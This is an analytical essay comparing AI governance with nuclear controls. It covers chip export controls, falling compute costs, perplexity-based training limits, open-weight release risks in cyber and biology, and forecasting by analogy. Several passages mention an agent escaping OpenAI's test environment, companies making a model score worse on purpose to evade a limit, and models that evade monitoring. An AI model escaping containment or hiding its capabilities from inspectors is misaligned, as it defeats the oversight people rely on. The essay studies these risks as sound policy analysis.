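People who want to restrict the inputs to AI often compare chips with uranium. This comparison is narrower than the one between AI and nuclear weapons, and easier to check, because it rests on two factual claims: that nobody can build a dangerous AI model without a large number of scarce chips, and that governments can find those chips and decide who gets them. Both claims are roughly true of the most capable models today, but the number of chips needed for any given ability keeps falling.

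### Why governments can control uranium

A bomb needs a minimum amount of enriched uranium or plutonium. If the lump is too small, neutrons escape through the surface before they can split enough atoms, and the chain reaction dies out.

Natural uranium is only about 0.7% uranium-235, the form a bomb needs. The other atoms behave almost identically, so separating them is difficult and expensive. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fissile Materials Basics* calls this step the main barrier to producing uranium for weapons. Power reactors typically use uranium enriched to between 3.5% and 5%, while weapons-grade uranium is usually 90% or more. A country can use plutonium instead, but it has to make it in a reactor and then extract it from highly radioactive fuel.

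The International Atomic Energy Agency plans its inspections around a "significant quantity", the approximate amount of material from which it cannot rule out that somebody could make a bomb. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA’s “Significant Quantity*, gives the current values:

| Material | Significant quantity |
|---|---|
| Plutonium | 8 kg |
| Uranium enriched to 20% or more | 25 kg of uranium-235 |
| Uranium enriched to less than 20% | 75 kg of uranium-235 |

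Inspectors try to visit often enough that a country could not divert this much between visits.

Moore points out that these amounts are not strict minimums, though they are often described that way. The US Department of Energy uses 4 kg for plutonium, half the agency's figure. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* argues for cutting the amounts for plutonium and highly enriched uranium to about an eighth, or 1 kg for plutonium. Moore estimates that even the Energy Department's figure would require inspectors to visit about twice as often, and the agency is already short of money. The official threshold is therefore partly a political compromise. But the correct figure, whatever it is, will be much the same in ten years because it depends mostly on how neutrons behave.

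Enrichment plants are also hard to hide, although modern ones are easier to hide than those of the 1940s because centrifuges need far less space and electricity. Western intelligence agencies found the centrifuge plant that Iran built inside a mountain at Fordow before it started operating. Control of these materials did not stop India, Pakistan or North Korea from getting the bomb, but only nine countries have nuclear weapons, and many more could afford them.

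### Where the chips come from

The supply of advanced AI chips is even more concentrated than the supply of uranium. The American company Nvidia dominates their design, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of them. TSMC depends on machines that use extreme ultraviolet light to print the finest patterns on silicon, and only the Dutch company ASML sells these machines.

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) argues that computing power is the best place to intervene in AI development. The other main technical inputs are data and algorithms, which people can copy at almost no cost. Chips are physical objects, so a seller can refuse to supply them. Training a leading model takes thousands of chips in a data center that draws a great deal of power, which makes the work easy to detect. Officials can also measure computing power and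 check what a company reports. A few firms control the hardest steps in chip production, and nobody can expand the supply quickly.

Some writers have turned this into a nonproliferation policy, which aims to stop a dangerous technology from reaching more states or groups. Hatz describes a 2024 proposal by Cullen O'Keefe called "Chips for Peace", after President Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace". Member countries would regulate their own most advanced AI, share its benefits widely, and together keep essential inputs such as chips from countries that stayed out. Critics say such clubs divide the world into countries that have the technology and countries that must ask for it. People make the same complaint about the nuclear treaty.

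Sastry and colleagues list several weaknesses in their case for controlling chips. Better algorithms and hardware let developers train equally capable models with fewer chips. A specialized model, such as one for biology, might be dangerous without needing much compute. Controls also encourage smuggling and give excluded countries a reason to build their own supply chain. Monitoring data centers could expose private information and trade secrets, and whoever decides who gets compute would hold a great deal of power. The paper therefore recommends exempting small-scale computing and regularly reviewing which chips the controls cover.

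Progress in algorithms is the most serious of these weaknesses in the comparison with uranium, because governments can pursue smugglers but cannot erase researchers' knowledge of a more efficient way to train a model.

### How quickly a fixed ability gets cheaper

Suppose that training a model with some dangerous ability costs *C* today, and that the cost of reaching the same ability falls by a factor *f* each year. After *t* years it costs *C*/*f*<sup>*t*</sup>. A group with a budget of *B* can afford it once that cost has fallen to *B*, which happens after

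*t* = ln(*C*/*B*) / ln *f* years.

If the ability costs $1 billion today, the group has $10 million and the cost falls threefold each year, the group will be able to afford it in ln 100 / ln 3, or about 4.2 years.

Epoch AI, a research organization, estimates *f* by comparing models' capabilities with the compute used to train them and separating the gains from better software from those due to more compute. In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI and elsewhere estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of text prediction halved about every eight months. That makes *f* about 2.8 and the wait about 4.4 years. Their estimates of the halving time ranged from five to 14 months, so the wait could be anything from 2.8 to 7.8 years.

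Those figures cover only software, and chips are improving too. Nvidia's CEO, Jensen Huang, said in an April 2026 interview with Patel that Moore's law gives a gain of about 25% a year. If compute gets cheaper at that rate, *f* rises to about 3.5 and the central estimate falls to about 3.6 years.

The data behind the 2024 estimate end in 2023, and progress has probably sped up since then. METR found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. If software efficiency alone were now improving at twice the earlier pace, a year's progress would cut the required compute about eightfold, and the wait would be 2.2 years. METR measured capability rather than efficiency, so this assumption about efficiency is a guess. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a METR employee as saying that efficiency gains appear to be a very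 large part of the acceleration. The recent fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss, which Cotra and Denain analyzed, doesn't show whether efficiency is improving faster, since larger training runs also lower the loss.

The wait could also be longer. The formula assumes that the group with $10 million learns about each improvement, but leading companies now keep many of theirs secret. The group would have to rediscover those unless somebody publishes them or a former employee shares them.

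For uranium, the equivalent of *f* is close to 1, so its logarithm is close to zero and the wait is extremely long. Centrifuges made enrichment cheaper, but no method will make a bomb from a few grams of uranium. A government that keeps the material away from a terrorist group this year can expect the same controls to work in 2040, whereas keeping chips away from the group delays it by some years, and the government has to decide how to use that time.

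Kahn and Horowitz likewise argue in their AI Frontiers article that export controls give a country time before its competitors catch up. They treat this as a reason to drop the nuclear framework. It is a good reason to expect less from chip controls, but a delay of three or four years could still be very valuable if, for example, it let governments prepare for engineered viruses.

The delay matters differently in a contest between states, because the formula concerns a fixed ability and the leaders will have moved past it by the time a follower reaches it. An army that wants better AI than its rival can benefit from controls for as long as they keep the rival behind. This is less reassuring to people worried about engineered viruses, because the ability to help make one is just as dangerous when better models exist elsewhere.

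### Ways around the controls

By late 2026 the best open-weight models, which were Chinese, were some months behind the best closed ones, a shorter lag than the difference in chips would suggest. Patel cited estimates that China can produce about a tenth as much computing power as the United States has. If efficiency improves 2.8-fold a year (*f* = 2.8), a developer with a tenth of the compute would need about 2.2 years to catch up through efficiency alone. At twice that pace, it would still need more than a year.

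The comparison is rough because China's total compute is a poor guide to how much its best laboratory has, and models can look closer on public tests than they are in daily use. But the gap is large enough to suggest that Chinese developers are getting help from something besides their legal supply of chips and the general progress of the field.

One possibility is that advanced Nvidia chips are being smuggled into China on a large scale, as reports mentioned by Kahn and Horowitz say. Another is Huang's view that scarcity has made Chinese researchers unusually inventive. Huang credits better algorithms with most of AI's advances.

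A third possibility is distillation, in which a developer sends a stronger model many questions and trains its own model to produce similar answers. This can cost far less than developing the same skills independently, because the stronger model's developer has already paid for the failed experiments. In September 2026 the US government issued an advisory about Chinese companies distilling American models. Distillation is hard to prevent without inconveniencing other users, because the questions can look just like a customer's. It is also hard to condemn in general, and the American companies that signed the July letter on open weights defend it.

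A customer who buys answers from an AI model can use them to train another model, a technique called distillation. Nuclear technology has no equivalent, because buying electricity from a reactor doesn't help a customer learn how to enrich uranium.

Anyone who distills, steals or downloads a model still needs chips to run it, which is the strongest part of the comparison with uranium. Patel argued that a million copies of a skilled AI hacker are much more dangerous than a thousand. Chip controls can limit how many copies a government or gang runs, even after it has obtained the model. They would do much less to prevent harm that requires only one copy, such as a model explaining to one person how to grow a virus.

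### What inspectors could check

A treaty limiting AI would need a way to catch cheats. In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), Mauricio Baker examined how inspectors had checked three kinds of nuclear agreement and what this implied for AI that depends on thousands of specialized chips. Baker concluded that, with substantial preparation, verifying an AI treaty need not be harder than the problems inspectors had managed in nuclear arms control. Engineers would have to develop affordable ways to check what chips had done without revealing a company's secrets. Governments would also need to set up an inspection system early, even if incomplete, so that they could extend it quickly if needed.

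Sastry and colleagues describe several tools for limiting AI by controlling chips. An international registry could record who owns each advanced chip, much as inspectors keep accounts of uranium. Cloud companies could report very large training runs. Chips could have limits on how fast they exchange data with one another, which would make it harder to combine thousands of them for training. For the riskiest runs, the hardware might require approval from several parties before starting. Some of these ideas still need basic research, and the paper suggests testing them in pilot projects. It cites the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, in which American and Soviet scientists showed that seismographs could check compliance with limits on nuclear tests.

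Baker's conclusion was reasonable for models that needed enormous training runs, but it depends on a model's danger staying closely linked to its chip use. An inspector can learn from a registry that 20,000 chips are in a certain building, but also needs a rule about what the owner may do with them. Governments have usually based such rules on the number of operations in a training run. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in 2025, required companies to report on models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. California's 2025 law on advanced AI uses the same threshold.

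A rule based on that number alone could now miss some of the models it was written for. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, said that most of the Claude models released in 2026 each took fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train, in many cases far fewer. Some of these were the most capable models of their time. Lawmakers could lower the threshold, but they would have to keep lowering it, and each reduction would bring in more harmless projects. The atomic energy agency, by contrast, has used the same significant quantities for decades.

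### Perplexity as a speed limit

Regulators could avoid this problem by measuring what a model can do instead of what went into it. On November 30, 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that AI companies agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. A company could pass each limit only after showing that it had adequate safeguards, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). The two men said that OpenAI had paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped from its test environment, and had lost ground to competitors as a result. They want shared rules so that cautious companies do not fall behind.

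They suggest using perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the average pretraining loss, so that average is also called log-perplexity. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had proposed the measure a week earlier. He expected further transformative abilities to appear when log-perplexity on OpenAI's test text reached about 0.68 to 0.70. With natural logarithms, that means a model gives the correct next piece of text a typical probability of about 50%.

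A limit based on a model's loss has an advantage over one based on counting operations, because a more efficient training method lowers the loss and so still brings the model closer to the limit. But Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that crossed it.

Even comparing two companies' scores takes care. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that models process text in pieces called tokens, and Anthropic's models divide each word into more tokens than OpenAI's do. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 200, but one divides it into 130 tokens and the other into 180. The first model's average loss is about 1.5 and the second's is about 1.1, so the second appears much closer to the limit. Dividing by the number of characters instead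 would mostly fix this, if both companies used the same test text.

Deliberate evasion is harder to fix. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, describe a hypothetical model that is extremely capable but never uses the letter Z. Its score would suffer because it would be badly wrong whenever a Z came up in the test text, but it could still do dangerous work. An inspector might notice a missing letter, though a company could choose something subtler. The company would want its model to look worse than it is, which is the reverse of the usual reason for cheating on tests. A country that hides plutonium has a similar motive, but it can't reduce the weight an inspector would measure.

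Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 with three objections. 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026) reports them with figures. The first is that the measure ignores reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same pretraining loss, but on Anthropic's own broad score of capability GPT-4o rates 127 and o1 rates 142.5. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137 against o3's 149. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

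Kaplan's second objection is that a company could evade the limit by changing its training to make the loss worse without weakening the model, at almost no cost. His third is that a limit on pretraining would push companies to do more reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk of teaching models to act against people's intentions. Anthropic trains its models on thousands of reinforcement learning environments, or practice tasks, and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) adds that Anthropic worries companies could spend a pause finding better ways to train.

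The figures for GPT-4.5 and o3 rule out pretraining loss as the only measure. They do not refute Pachocki's proposal, because he suggested limits based on "perplexity and other measurements" and acknowledged that his measure left out progress after pretraining. Larsen and colleagues think a perplexity limit would be better than no limit, but worse than other ways of slowing development. Kaplan would also track how capable models are after all their training, how well they can evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. These are closer to what people fear but harder to measure, and two honest inspectors could disagree about the result.

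Chips would still be useful to inspectors under such a system, because a large cluster of them is one of the few signs that an undeclared model might exist. Inspectors could use clusters to find these models, then test what the models can do. Neither step would help much with a small group that trains a dangerous model on a few hundred chips.

### Amodei and Huang on selling chips to China

In January 2026, as the United States moved to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China, Dario Amodei of Anthropic compared this to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’* (2026) also quotes him as saying that the decision had "incredible national security implications". NDTV's *Jensen Huang Slams Dario Amodei's 'Nukes To North Korea' AI Chip Analogy* reports that the government approved the sales on condition that it receive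 a 25% fee. In April, Patel repeated a version of Amodei's remark to Huang, who called the comparison "lunacy". Patel then suggested enriched uranium as the comparison instead, and Huang called that "a lousy analogy".

Both men have money at stake. Huang wants to sell chips in China, and Amodei's company competes with Chinese developers. Their factual claims can be checked separately from their motives.

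According to Semafor's *Anthropic* (2026), Amodei's premise is that the United States is "many years ahead of China" in making chips. This is mostly right, although much of the lead belongs to TSMC in Taiwan and ASML in the Netherlands. Export controls keep ASML's best machines out of China. Patel said that Chinese factories were therefore stuck at what the industry calls 7 nanometers, while Nvidia was moving to 3 and then 2 (smaller numbers mean newer generations). He estimated that Huawei's 910C chip performs between a third and a half as well as Nvidia's H200.

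Huang's premise is that China already has all the chips it needs. He said that Anthropic's Mythos was trained on a "fairly mundane" amount of computing power that is abundant in China, and that Chinese companies can make up for weaker chips by using more of them, since they have plenty of electricity. McCandlish's figures support the first of these claims. One of Nvidia's Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H200, can perform about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, and in practice perhaps 40% of that. At that rate, 10<sup>26</sup> operations would take about 30,000 chips running for 100 days. With chips a third to half as fast, it would take 60,000 to 90,000. Huang says that Huawei has shipped millions. If 100,000 of them went to one laboratory, it could probably manage a training run of this size.

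But a developer needs compute for much more than one successful training run. Researchers use a great deal on experiments before the final run, and serving customers afterward takes more. Patel noted that leading figures at DeepSeek and Qwen, two of China's best AI developers, say a shortage of compute is holding them back. Huang himself said the United States has 100 times as much compute as anywhere else, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that China would gain little from more.

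Huang also argued, wrongly, that the controls could work only if China had no compute at all. Having fewer chips can still delay a country's progress. Patel gave an example of how such a delay can help. Anthropic had recently said that its model Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious faults in widely used software, including one that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system designed to be especially secure. The company withheld the model from the public and gave American companies early access so that they could repair their software. If a Chinese developer had reached that ability first, those companies might not have had the extra weeks to make repairs.

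Huang's better argument is that, in the longer term, Chinese developers who cannot buy Nvidia's chips will write their software for Huawei's, and American companies may lose both the market and their influence over it. Sastry and colleagues also raised the concern that controls could encourage a separate supply chain. Patel replied to Huang that selling iPhones and Teslas in China had not stopped Chinese companies from building their own phones and cars. Huang answered that people can easily change cars but find it hard to leave a computing system. Both points are plausible, and which matters more depends on whether China would slow its own chip program if it could buy American chips. That seems unlikely, given how much its government worries about depending on the United States.

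Amodei is therefore closer to the truth about chips, but his comparison exaggerates the effect of a sale. North Korea could use a warhead the day it arrived. A shipment of H200s would let a Chinese company train and run more models, somewhat sooner, mostly for ordinary customers. Enriched uranium is a closer match, since it too has civilian uses and needs further work before it can do harm. But the seller of 25 kilograms of uranium-235 knows that the buyer may have enough for one bomb, while the seller of 30,000 chips can't predict what the buyer will be able to train with them in three years.

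## Does releasing weights help attackers or defenders more?

Publishing a nuclear bomb design helps attackers and does almost nothing for defenders, because nobody can make a city safe from a nuclear bomb. When someone publishes a software flaw, programmers usually fix it. People who compare AI to nuclear weapons therefore expect released weights to favor attackers, while people who compare it to open-source software, including the companies behind the July 2026 open letter, expect released weights to favor defenders.

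The many-eyes argument for open-source software is weak when applied to an AI model's own faults. But a capable AI model can find faults in ordinary programs, which programmers can repair in the usual way. Whether attackers or defenders gain more from a release then depends largely on who acts first on the faults the model finds.

### What a release adds

Two papers shaped this debate before anyone had measured much. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, set out six steps for estimating the marginal risk of open-weight models. One of their examples was the use of AI to find faults in software:

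1. Name the threat, including who would misuse the model and with what resources. Their attackers ranged from lone hackers to states.
2. Describe the risk that exists without open-weight models. Attackers already had free tools for finding faults, and they need only one fault that works, while defenders have to deal with all of them.
3. Describe the existing defenses. Companies pay outsiders to report faults, and they use several layers of protection so that a single fault does not expose everything.
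4. Look for evidence that open-weight models add to the risk. Kapoor and colleagues knew of no case in which criminals had successfully used one to find faults. They also doubted that a closed model's owner could reliably tell a criminal searching for faults from a programmer doing the same.
5. Ask how easily defenders could respond. They can use the same AI models, and they have better access to their own systems.
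6. State the assumptions. This analysis assumed that defenders would keep access to the best tools and invest in using them, and that more capable models would not greatly change the balance.

Kapoor and colleagues concluded that the marginal risk from finding faults was low at the time, but they reached the opposite conclusion about fake sexual images of real people. Open-weight models had made such images much easier for nonexperts to produce and had already done clear harm, and the victims had no good defense. Checked against the six steps, six of the seven earlier studies of misuse were incomplete. Experts had often disagreed because they were examining different steps.

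Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that the method does not weigh a release's benefits against its risks. It also cannot cover dangers that nobody has thought of, and it can mislead when developers compare each release only with the previous one. If each new open-weight model makes an attack 10% more likely to succeed than the last one did, every release looks nearly harmless, but after ten releases the attack is 2.6 times as likely to succeed. Developers can avoid this by also comparing each model with a fixed baseline, such as what people could do with a search engine. According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), most evaluations still do not systematically compare models with existing tools.

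In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) were more worried about future models. They agreed that open release had usually done more good than harm, but expected the reverse for some highly capable models. This would happen if a model could contribute to extreme harm and its release helped attackers more than defenders. The case for release would be weaker still if a safer arrangement could provide most of the same benefits. They suggested giving weights only to selected researchers, or widening access in stages. A model too dangerous to release at first might become safe to release later, once society had better defenses.

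Seger and colleagues used a list of questions from Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe to judge which side a release helps. The list asks whether attackers would have got the knowledge anyway, whether each side can use it, how many people will work on a defense, whether a good fix exists, and how hard the fix is to distribute. For ordinary software, the answers favor defenders because attackers often find the flaws anyway, a patch usually solves the problem, and automatic updates deliver it. Seger and colleagues tentatively concluded that the answers would favor defenders less for AI models. Most of their reasons concern flaws in the AI model itself, so the answer may be different for flaws that a model finds in other people's programs.

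### An example with invented numbers

Every number in this example is invented. Suppose that criminals attack a certain kind of business *N* times a year, that an attack on an unrepaired target succeeds with probability *p*, and that defenders repair a share *r* of the targets before the attackers reach them. The expected number of successful attacks is

*N* × *p* × (1 − *r*).

Suppose criminals attempt 1,000 attacks on businesses a year, defenders repair none of the targets in time, and 5% of the attacks succeed, for a total of 50. A developer then publishes the weights of an AI model that is good at finding security flaws. Attempts double to 2,000 and the success rate doubles to 10%, which would produce 200 successful attacks if defenders did nothing. But defenders can use the model too. If they repair more than 75% of the targets before criminals attack them, fewer than 50 attacks succeed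 and the release has made businesses safer.

The share of faults that defenders repair first depends on their speed. Suppose attackers take 30 days on average to reach a given fault and defenders take *d* days on average to repair it. If both times vary randomly, following exponential distributions, defenders repair the fault first with probability *r* = 30/(30 + *d*).

| Average repair time | Targets repaired first | Successful attacks a year | Change from before the release |
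|---|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 91% | 18 | −32 |
| 10 days | 75% | 50 | 0 |
| 30 days | 50% | 100 | +50 |
| 90 days | 25% | 150 | +100 |
| No repair possible | 0% | 200 | +150 |

The same release therefore helps defenders if they repair faults in three days, but helps attackers if repairs take a month. The last row is the situation people have in mind when they compare AI with a bomb. If an equally capable open-weight model already existed, both sides would be using it, and the release would change very little in any row.

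A developer can also change the result by letting defenders use the model first. If repairs take 30 days on average, a 60-day head start would leave about 14% of targets unrepaired when everyone else got the model. Attackers would reach half of those first, so about 14 attacks would succeed instead of 100. This covers only faults that exist when the head start begins. Programmers would have to run the model on any code they write later before publishing it.

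Successful exploits can become more frequent even when AI speeds up attackers and defenders equally. *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) gives a numerical example in which AI makes both sides four times as fast. The number of open faults stays the same, but successful exploits rise from 2.06 to 8.24 per unit of time because new faults also appear four times as fast. If attackers gain more from AI than defenders do, the rate rises to 13.23.

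### Biology

In biology the repair share is close to zero, at least until a vaccine is ready. Repairs therefore offset almost none of any increase in successful attacks, so the most important factor is how much an AI model helps attackers.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran the largest public trial of this question, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. In the summer of 2025, they gave 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, eight weeks in a real laboratory. They randomly assigned 77 participants access to the internet and the best AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 access to the internet only. Everyone worked without human guidance on five tasks that resemble the work of producing a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus.

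Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five (6.6%) in the internet group. Participants with AI got further through most of the steps, and 68.8% of them managed to grow cells, compared with 55.3% of the internet group. That difference fell just short of statistical significance. The AI models often recommended the wrong materials for assembling DNA, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

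The trial is good evidence against a very large effect, but it could easily have missed a moderate one. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but so few people succeeded that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Pooling all the tasks, they estimated that AI raised the success rate 1.4-fold, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a small hindrance) to 2.62 (more than a doubling).

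The trial ran with the developers' filters for dangerous requests switched off, so its results are a fair guide to released weights of similar ability. But it tested models from mid-2025, and AI has improved a great deal since. Participants also did not have to obtain materials or equip a laboratory, which a real attacker would have to do.

For those models, the evidence fits Zuzanna Warso's comparison with a laboratory handbook better than one with a bomb design. But the bomb comparison is right about defense, so the conclusion would change if a trial of newer models found that many more novices succeeded.

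### Leaving dangerous material out of training

People can remove the safeguards that a developer adds to released weights, so some developers try to stop the model from learning dangerous material. This avoids the difficulty of removing one ability from a finished model.

*Deep Ignorance* (2025) describes a test of this approach on knowledge related to biological threats. The researchers filtered the relevant documents out of the pretraining text, then tried to restore the knowledge through further training. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of this training on about 300 million tokens, more than had been tried in the earlier studies the researchers compared. In all but one of the comparisons, the filtered models resisted better than models protected in other ways. Further training on harmless text didn't restore the knowledge either.

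This is encouraging for open release because it suggests that a developer could publish a useful model that is poor at one dangerous subject and expensive to retrain in it. A rich attacker could still pay for more retraining than the researchers tried, and the filtered information would still be available in libraries. But filtering is more likely to stop novices than rich attackers.

Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, tried something similar with hacking before it released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November 2026. Maier (2026) summarizes the company's account in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*. Moonshot had noticed that its models got better at exploiting software faults with further training, although it had not set out to teach them this. It traced the improvement to security material in two later stages of training and removed that material from both, while keeping general programming tasks. It then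 tested whether the model could use recently disclosed faults to take control of real programs, such as the core (or kernel) of the Linux operating system, within three attempts.

Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives Moonshot's results for this test:

| AI model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the previous version | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro trained with the security material | 90.5% |
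| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model | 85.7% |

The removal doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. The model still solved more than twice as many tasks as its predecessor. Moonshot deserves credit for publishing both figures, which few developers do, but the removal alone weakened the model far too little to make it safe.

Filtering probably works less well for hacking because hacking overlaps so much with ordinary programming. A programmer who understands how a program handles memory already knows much of what is needed to exploit a memory bug. Facts about a particular pathogen are easier to separate from the rest of biology. Moonshot also did not change the original pretraining, whereas *Deep Ignorance* tested filtering from the start of pretraining, so the two results do not show how much better a thorough filter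 for hacking might work.

Moonshot's stronger defense of the release is that it adds little risk beyond that of existing models. The company says it does not want open weights to advance AI's hacking abilities, and that K3.1 Pro is behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. DeepSeek's open-weight model also scored higher on Moonshot's test, so by that measure the release added little risk. Moonshot argues that open access also helps defenders, such as people checking old code that rarely gets a security review.

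### Finding and fixing software faults

Independent tests are less reassuring about what the release added. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint evaluation by the British institute and its American counterpart, found that Kimi K3, the previous version, was well behind the best closed models in July. On average, it completed 17 of the 32 steps needed to take over a simulated company network, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. It never gained full control in 41 attempts to exploit faults in the Chrome browser's code, while the best models did so in about 20.

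Less than five months later, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) described K3.1 Pro as the first open-weight model to reach that level on the institute's new simulated networks. Martin (2026), in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*, reports that K3.1 Pro completed an attack on a small company network in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two of ten, too few attempts for the difference to be meaningful. Neither model could break into the hardest network. K3.1 Pro refused none of the tasks, and each successful attack cost about $42, so a criminal could afford to attack many targets.

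Moonshot's comparison with DeepSeek suggests that the release added little risk, while AISI's tests suggest that it made a new level of ability freely available. Both results can be correct, because exploiting one known fault is a narrower skill than working through a whole network. A developer who relied only on Moonshot's comparison would have underestimated the marginal risk.

AISI's simulated networks had no human defenders, so the results do not show that K3.1 Pro could break into a well-run company. They also do not measure what defenders could do with the same model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concluded in February that it was uncertain whether AI helped attackers or defenders more. It gave one reason to expect defenders to adopt AI more slowly. Operators of critical systems need to know that an AI tool is reliable before they use it, and they lack standard ways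 of checking, whereas attackers can tolerate mistakes.

Direct contests between AI attackers and AI defenders have produced seemingly conflicting results. *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (2026) reports that an AI attacker won 115 of 117 rounds in which an AI defender changed a program's code to keep the attacker out. In one of those wins, the repair stopped the original attack, but the attacker read the repair and found another way in. The rounds came from continuing sessions, so they are not independent trials.

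*Certifying Ghosts* (2026) cites an experiment with results more favorable to defenders. In 23 contests, AI defenders patched 54.3% of the faults, and AI attackers gained entry in 28.3% of cases. But when the defenders also had to keep the system running and stop every intrusion, their lead was no longer statistically significant.

Much of the conflict comes from how the researchers define a win. AI defenders score well when each repaired fault counts as a win, and much worse when they have to keep a persistent attacker out altogether. The stricter standard is closer to what a company wants, but a real company also has other layers of protection and staff who can disconnect a machine, so an attacker who breaks into one program does not always take over the network.

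Real break-ins also depend less on newly discovered faults than these contests suggest. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) cites Verizon figures in which attackers exploited a software fault in 20% of breaches, misused login details in 22% and tricked people with fake messages in 16%. In many of the breaches that exploited a software fault, the fault was already known and the owner had not installed the patch. An AI model could help such owners a great deal by writing and testing repairs or identifying the most urgent patches, but discovering new faults would not help them.

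Simulations support the emphasis on repair. In *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (2026), a company that finds faults faster than it can fix them builds up a backlog, and its staff get worse at choosing what to fix first. The company becomes safer only if it can also repair more faults or limit how far an attacker can move between systems. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) gives an example of the reverse, where AI speeds up patching so much that finding faults becomes the slow step and the number of exploits grows without limit, so defenders have to find faults quickly as well as fix them quickly.

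The comparison with open-source software fits better for programs with active maintainers and automatic updates, such as web browsers. Their makers can use a new AI model to find faults in the code and send repairs to most users within days, as in the top rows of the invented example. But a hospital scanner may run on software whose maker has gone out of business, so nobody will repair the faults the model finds. In that respect the scanner is closer to the city facing a bomb, although the possible harm is far smaller.

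Most organizations are somewhere between the browser and the scanner, and extra time helps them only if they use it. The United States restricted access to Mythos 5 in June 2026, and by November anyone could download a model of similar hacking ability. That gave defenders about five months. A company that spent that time installing patches has less to fear from K3.1 Pro.

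## Do analogies or explanatory models predict better?

Defenders preparing for the next release like K3.1 Pro need to forecast what AI models will be able to do and by when. They can start from past cases, extend a trend, or reason from an explanation of how AI improves. Forecasters have tried all three methods, often on subjects other than AI, and some have checked how accurate their forecasts were.

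### Where past cases predict well

The outside view, or forecasting from similar past cases, has its best record in construction. Kahneman and Amos Tversky described the method in 1979, and the planning researcher Bent Flyvbjerg later supplied data for it. In 2002 he and two colleagues compared the estimated and final costs of 258 transport projects. On average, rail projects cost 45% more than planned, bridges and tunnels 34% more, and roads 20% more.

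British transport officials turned such figures into a procedure in 2004. A planner picks the class of project, looks up how far past projects in it went over budget, and raises the estimate depending on how much risk the client will accept. For rail, adding 40% would have covered the overruns on half of past projects, and adding 57% would have covered four-fifths. Engineers applied this to a proposed Edinburgh tram line with a base estimate of £255 million. Its promoters had added a quarter for surprises, giving about £320 million, while the 57% increase gave £400 million. The line opened in 2014, on a revised route, and cost £776 million. The outside view gave a closer estimate than the promoters' own, but it was still only about half the final cost.

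A forecaster with few precedents can learn much less than Flyvbjerg could from 58 rail projects. Suppose that all *n* past cases ended the same way and that each was an independent result of the same process. At the 95% confidence level, the true frequency of that outcome could still be as low as 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup>, which is 95% for 58 cases and 37% for three. Kokotajlo's three conquests all succeeded, but they support an even weaker conclusion than three such cases would.

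The formula also assumes that the next case will come from the same process as the earlier ones. This is usually true of a new railway, but when people argue over the reference class for advanced AI, they are disagreeing about whether it is true of AI.

### Experts with lists of analogies

When no large class of similar cases exists, experts usually fall back on analogies. Green and Armstrong (2007), in *Structured analogies for forecasting*, tested whether a stricter procedure improves such forecasts. They described eight conflicts to experts and asked them to predict what the parties decided. In one, artists had occupied a gallery to demand money from their government. Experts using unaided judgment were right 32% of the time, little better than chance.

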